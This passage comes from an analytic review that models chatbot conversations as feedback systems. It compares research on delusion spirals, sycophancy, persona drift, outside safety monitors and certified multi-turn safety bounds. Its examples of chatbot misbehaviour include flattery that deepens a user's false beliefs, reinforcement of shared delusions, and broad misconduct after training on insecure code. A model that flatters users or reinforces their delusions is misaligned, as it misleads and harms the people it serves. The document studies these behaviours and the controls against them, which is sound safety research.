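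DelusionScore and Gubernaut score the user's message before the chatbot answers, so they avoid the extra delay that made the robot in the first section oscillate. They still can't detect any effect on the user until the user's next message. ERGO can respond sooner because it measures the chatbot's reply directly, but it needs token probabilities. OpenAI provides these for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which makes the entropy estimate less accurate. Sharma hasn't measured how much Gubernaut slows a conversation.

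A noisy sensor is safer with an actuator whose effects are small and easy to reverse, because unnecessary corrections then do much less harm. A false alarm from DelusionScore may make the chatbot too cautious for one reply, but the next score can correct this. An unnecessary reset by ERGO deletes the chatbot's earlier replies and may lose details that the user still needs. Khalid and colleagues found that the lowest threshold they tried caused the most resets but never gave better results than the threshold they chose.

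## What the cases share and where the comparison with a regulated system fails

The eight cases differ most in whether anything measures the conversation while it is still going on:

| Case | State variable | Who measures it | Set point | What pushes it back or onward | Turns | Return after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couples in conflict | Positive minus negative behaviour | Observers, afterwards | None, except perhaps in the repair term | Moods fade; the partner's influence is near zero on average | 150 six-second windows | Not tested |
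| Drift from instructions | Divergence from GPT-4.1 | Researchers, afterwards | None shown | Reminders push back | 8 | Not shown |
| Models talking to models | Content of the text | Researchers, afterwards | None | Earlier text and each model's habits | 15 to 80 | In about a fifth of displaced runs |
| Flattery and belief | User's confidence in a falsehood | Nobody; it is calculated | None | Flattery pushes onward, outside evidence back | 100 | Only in the equations |
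| Delusion in chat logs | Chance of a delusional message | A language model, afterwards | None | Earlier delusional messages push onward, then fade | Median of 14 messages | Not tested |
| Distress | Emotion in each message | Language models, afterwards | None | Possibly the other speaker's replies | 5 to 8 in experiments | Partial, in one frustrated model |
| Persona | Position on the Assistant Axis | Software, at every token | A minimum value | Capping pushes back, emotional messages onward | Up to 15 | Partial, with the user's help |
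| Outside controllers | Delusion score, resistance, hostility or uncertainty | Software, during the conversation | Resistance of 0.15; thresholds elsewhere | Inserted instructions and resets | About 6 to 34 | Not tested separately from the end of the provocation |

### Equilibria, controllers and amplification

In the first six rows, nobody chose a value for the conversation to return to. The scores came from recordings, logs or equations, so they could not influence what anyone said next. These cases have at most an equilibrium. *Drift No More?* offers its equation only as a "conceptual and mathematical lens" and reports that divergence sometimes grew again after a reminder.

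Only the last two rows contain controllers. Activation capping has a set point but operates entirely within the computation of a single token. Among the systems that work through text, the delusion score and ERGO's uncertainty measure both feed back into the conversation, but neither system has a set point.

The evidence for mutual amplification is weaker than the word "spiral" suggests. The flattery model assumes mutual amplification. In the chat logs, the combined influence of person and chatbot on each other was about a hundredth of the level required for mutual escalation, while the chatbot's influence on itself was close to a threshold.

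Experiments also suggest that a model's own earlier text can make its later answers worse. Deleting a model's earlier replies improves its answers about videos, but deletion also shifts the remaining text to new positions, which might itself help. *The Cost of Conversation* therefore hid the replies from five models and left everything else in place. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 percentage points, about as much as with deletion, so the replies themselves were lowering accuracy.

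### One score and one step of memory

Any single score can miss the change that matters. Suppose a user's tone and conviction both start 10 units above their usual levels. If the deviation in tone halves each turn while the deviation in conviction grows by 10%, then after ten turns her tone is practically back to normal, but her conviction is about 26 units above its usual level. A monitor that tracks only tone would report a recovery. The same problem arises with models, so *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's stated beliefs separately from its actions when it has tools.

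Engineers routinely track many variables at once, but doing so here would take more data than a typical conversation provides. With five scores for each speaker, there are ten variables, and the next value of each may depend on the current values of all ten, which makes 100 coefficients. A conversation of 14 messages, the median in the chat logs, contains only 70 scores. Researchers would have to pool many conversations, and they could then mistake the effect of a shared topic on both speakers for one speaker's influence on the other.

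The one-variable rule also assumes that the latest score is enough to predict the next one, although a chat model reads the whole transcript. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested how much the older text matters by blocking eight models' access to the passages that had introduced certain details. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

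Two kinds of memory can look identical at first. Suppose the opening message departs from the usual level by 10 units, and each later departure is either half the previous one or half the average of all earlier ones. Both rules give a departure of 5 after one turn, but after 20 turns the first gives practically nothing, while the second gives 1.25. A researcher who estimated φ from neighbouring messages could therefore badly underestimate how long an early insult matters.

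One could treat the whole transcript as the state. The interface keeps no other memory, so the transcript, the model and its settings together determine the probabilities of the next reply. But the transcript grows with every turn, so it has no equilibrium. Only a summary of it, such as a score, can have one, and experiments would have to test whether the summary's current value predicts its later values.

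*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares a model's replies given the full conversation history with its replies given only the previous exchange and the new prompt. If a score has the same distribution in both conditions across many conversations, one step of memory is probably enough for it.

### People who want something and can leave

Unlike a room whose temperature is being regulated, a customer who argues with an airline's chatbot has a goal, which is to get a refund. She may sound angry because politeness failed. In a sense, her goal makes her more like a controller, because she compares each reply with what she wants and adjusts her behaviour. Her anger is then her actuator rather than the quantity she is regulating, and a model of her anger alone would leave out her goal.

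People may also respond less than the equations assume. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans to consider a controversial question. Some debated it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side, and the others read a statement. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after a debate with the standard chatbot and 0.75 after reading, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's position moved by 1.19 points in the standard version and by 1.48 when it had personal information about its opponent.

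The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. These averages ignore direction, so a group would score 1 if half its members moved up a point and half moved down a point. Jiang and colleagues also took GPT-4o's starting position from its instructions instead of asking it for a rating. The average gap at the start was 3.46 out of a possible 4, so the chatbot had little room to move except towards the person.

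The participants' view of the chatbot was inaccurate too. The gap between their own ratings and the chatbot's closed by about 44% of the scale's range, but they perceived a change of only about 29%. A better model would use the position the person thinks the chatbot holds, which researchers would have to ask about during the conversation.

Everyone in the debates had to stay for at least ten minutes, so the study can't show when people give up. In ordinary use, users can seem to calm down as a group because the upset ones leave. Suppose half of 100 users are upset, half are calm, and nobody's mood ever changes. If 20% of the upset users and 5% of the calm ones leave after each turn, only 30% of the remaining users are upset after five turns. Researchers can avoid this error by following the same people and treating departure as a separate outcome whose probability depends on the current score.

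### Values that expire and stable delusions

A fitted coefficient describes one version of a model. Most of the nineteen chat logs with a known model involved GPT-4o, so we can't use an equation fitted to them to predict how a conversation with a newer chatbot will go.

The stability condition still applies to new releases, and developers can measure its inputs again. They could run the same edited transcripts through every new release and recalculate the chatbot's slope and inertia within a day. Estimates for the human half of the loop are harder to update. People probably change more slowly than chatbots do, but they also learn what to expect from chatbots.

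A conversation can also be stable without being good for anyone. For example, if a chatbot and a user agree that the user can see the future, their conversation may be very stable.

Control theorists can accept this objection, because they define acceptable states separately from stable ones. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) calls the acceptable states the good set. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that the system never leaves once inside. A stable shared delusion would fail this test if the good set excluded it. The mathematics does not determine what belongs in the good set, and Virgo and colleagues leave that choice to the observer.

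### Explanations without a regulated level

A dialogue can drift, change suddenly and level off without the speakers amplifying each other. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, including the helpful Assistant. They are unsure how completely this explains a chatbot's behaviour. On such a view, the model infers from the transcript what sort of character is speaking and what sort of conversation it is, then writes a plausible continuation.

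Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put a similar idea into an equation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular character would. Then they asked a new question. The log-odds that the model answers in character are:

log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

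Here b is the starting value, N is the number of examples and γ is the weight of the evidence. The constant α makes each further example count for less. The term a·m is the effect of steering the activations with strength m. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour in data not used to fit it.

To see what this implies, take b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering:

| Examples | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
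|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Answers in character | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The researchers fixed all the examples in advance, so no speaker was provoking another, even though the switch would look on a graph like an escalation that reaches a ceiling. Steering against the character with a·m = −2 would move the halfway point from 36 examples to 64, so steering by a constant amount delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

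Evidence in this equation never fades, so only evidence for a different character can bring the model back. Suppose one dialogue has been affectionate for 10 turns and another for 40, both have reached the same warmth score, and the user then becomes businesslike in both. The one-variable feedback rule predicts equally fast recoveries because both start from the same score. The inference account predicts a slower recovery after 40 turns, but so would a feedback rule with a long memory.

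A sharper test would change what the messages mean by presenting the same affectionate exchange either as the conversation so far or as lines from a play the user is editing. If only the warmth score matters, the two versions should affect the next reply equally. If the model is inferring what kind of conversation it is in, the play version should have much less effect. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel from training, in which models trained to write insecure code can start behaving badly in other ways, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

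The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. Bigelow and colleagues tested lists of prepared answers, but in a real chat the model writes half of the transcript. Each reply it writes in a new character is then further evidence for that character, so inference could drive the positive feedback.

A different explanation comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk that the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed from the 1960s. It describes how speakers keep understanding each other by repairing problems as they notice them. If a caller asks for a table on the fifth and the host replies "The fifth of May?", the caller can say "No, June," because the reply shows how the host understood the request.

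Repair resembles negative feedback, but its strength depends on whether someone notices the problem, not on how big the problem is. Suppose a chatbot gets a travel date wrong by one day and asks the user to confirm it. In another conversation, the date is off by a month, but only in a calculation the user never sees. A proportional controller would correct the larger error more strongly. The repair account predicts that the user will fully correct the one-day error and leave the one-month error uncorrected.

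Repair may also work less well with a language model than between people. *Lost with a Map* found that the model can still access outdated details where they first appeared, even after an update. Correcting a date, for example, adds the new date to the transcript but doesn't remove the old one.

### What a guarantee would need

A safety guarantee has to cover conversations that nobody has tested. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) sets out how to prove a lower limit on the chance that a conversation stays safe. The proof needs a defined safe region, a limit on how much each message can vary, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state, the user's message and the reply.

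The one-variable rule shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a conversation is safe if its score is within 10 units of equilibrium, and each message can push the score by at most 3. If φ is 0.5, a departure of 10 becomes at most 5 + 3 = 8, so the conversation can never leave the safe region. If φ is 0.9, the same departure can become 9 + 3 = 12, and the guarantee fails. The safe region defines what has to be proved, and the proof requires both the limit and the value of φ.

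Language models choose their words partly at random, so Liu and colleagues work with probabilities. If every turn has at least a 95% chance of staying safe, whatever came before, the chance that ten turns all stay safe is at least 60%. That minimum falls to 36% for 20 turns and 8% for 50.

Sorting conversations into kinds can improve the bound on the probability that every turn is safe. Suppose that a turn is safe with probability 0.98 when the conversation stays within one kind, but only 0.7 when it switches to another. With 17 ordinary turns and three switches, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. Treating all 20 turns as switches would give less than 0.1%. But the 24% applies only if the conversation switches no more than three times, and users can change the subject as often as they like.

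Another proposed improvement can't work as stated. Liu and colleagues define p as the minimum probability that a turn stays safe, and β as the minimum probability that it both stays safe and keeps a certain share of its distance from the unsafe region. They argue that β^k is a better bound for k turns than p^k whenever β is larger than p. But a turn can't be more likely to meet both conditions than to meet the first, so the true β is never larger than p. They report 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p for Llama 2 7B, a difference that must come from how they estimated the two numbers.

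The guarantee is also narrow. In the main experiments, it covers changes of up to five characters to a reference message, so it doesn't apply to a user who says something else. GPT-4o's bound was 55% for five turns and 32% for ten. In tests with such changes, the model stayed safe in 88% and 73% of trials, respectively. The researchers estimated the bounds by sampling, and they acknowledge that their sample of safe conversations may not represent hostile ones.

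The transition rule is the hardest requirement to meet. Liu and colleagues represent the dialogue history as a list of numbers from a small text-embedding model. This list doesn't fully determine the next reply, because two transcripts can have nearly the same list but differ in a detail that changes the reply. Even with a valid rule, if each turn has a 95% chance of being safe, a developer can guarantee at least a 90% chance of safety for only two turns.

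### Whether a good regulator has to contain a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that successful regulation requires a model of the thing being regulated. Taken at face value, this would mean that a program that keeps users calm must contain a model of its users. Some AI researchers still build on the idea. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, use it to discuss how AI systems could represent their surroundings.

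The theorem proves much less. Conant and Ashby define success as making the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, minimising its entropy. If a regulator takes different actions in the same situation and they lead to different outcomes, it could make the results more predictable by always choosing the action with the more common outcome. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome in each situation, and the simplest version always takes the same action there. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

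Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. A regulator that copies the system's state would qualify as a model. So would a program that inserts a calming instruction whenever a user is hostile, even though it has no information about why the user is angry. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, and no program can directly observe a user's beliefs.

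A predictable outcome can still be bad. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post imagines a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with garbage. The result is perfectly predictable, so by this definition the regulator is doing well. Another reader replies that Conant and Ashby used "good" only to mean keeping things regular.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. So even if a chatbot regulated a conversation successfully, the theorem would not show that it contained a detailed model of the user.

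Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Information must arrive before the regulator knows which task it will face, the regulator must have reason to store as little as possible, and the possible tasks must be varied enough for every relevant difference to matter. Software that condenses a long conversation is in roughly this position, because it has to decide what to keep before the user asks the next question. A chatbot that can reread the full transcript has much less need to store a model.

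Conant and Ashby consider correcting an error inferior to acting on its cause, because correction always lets some error occur first. A cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature, but only after the temperature has fallen. If the skin senses cold air, the body can produce heat before the blood cools. In a dialogue, software could use the information that the airline has just refused a refund to prepare a careful explanation before the customer gets angry. To do this well, it needs information about how such news usually affects people.

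That knowledge can go out of date. Conant and Ashby note that if a system changes over time, its regulator's model has to change with it.
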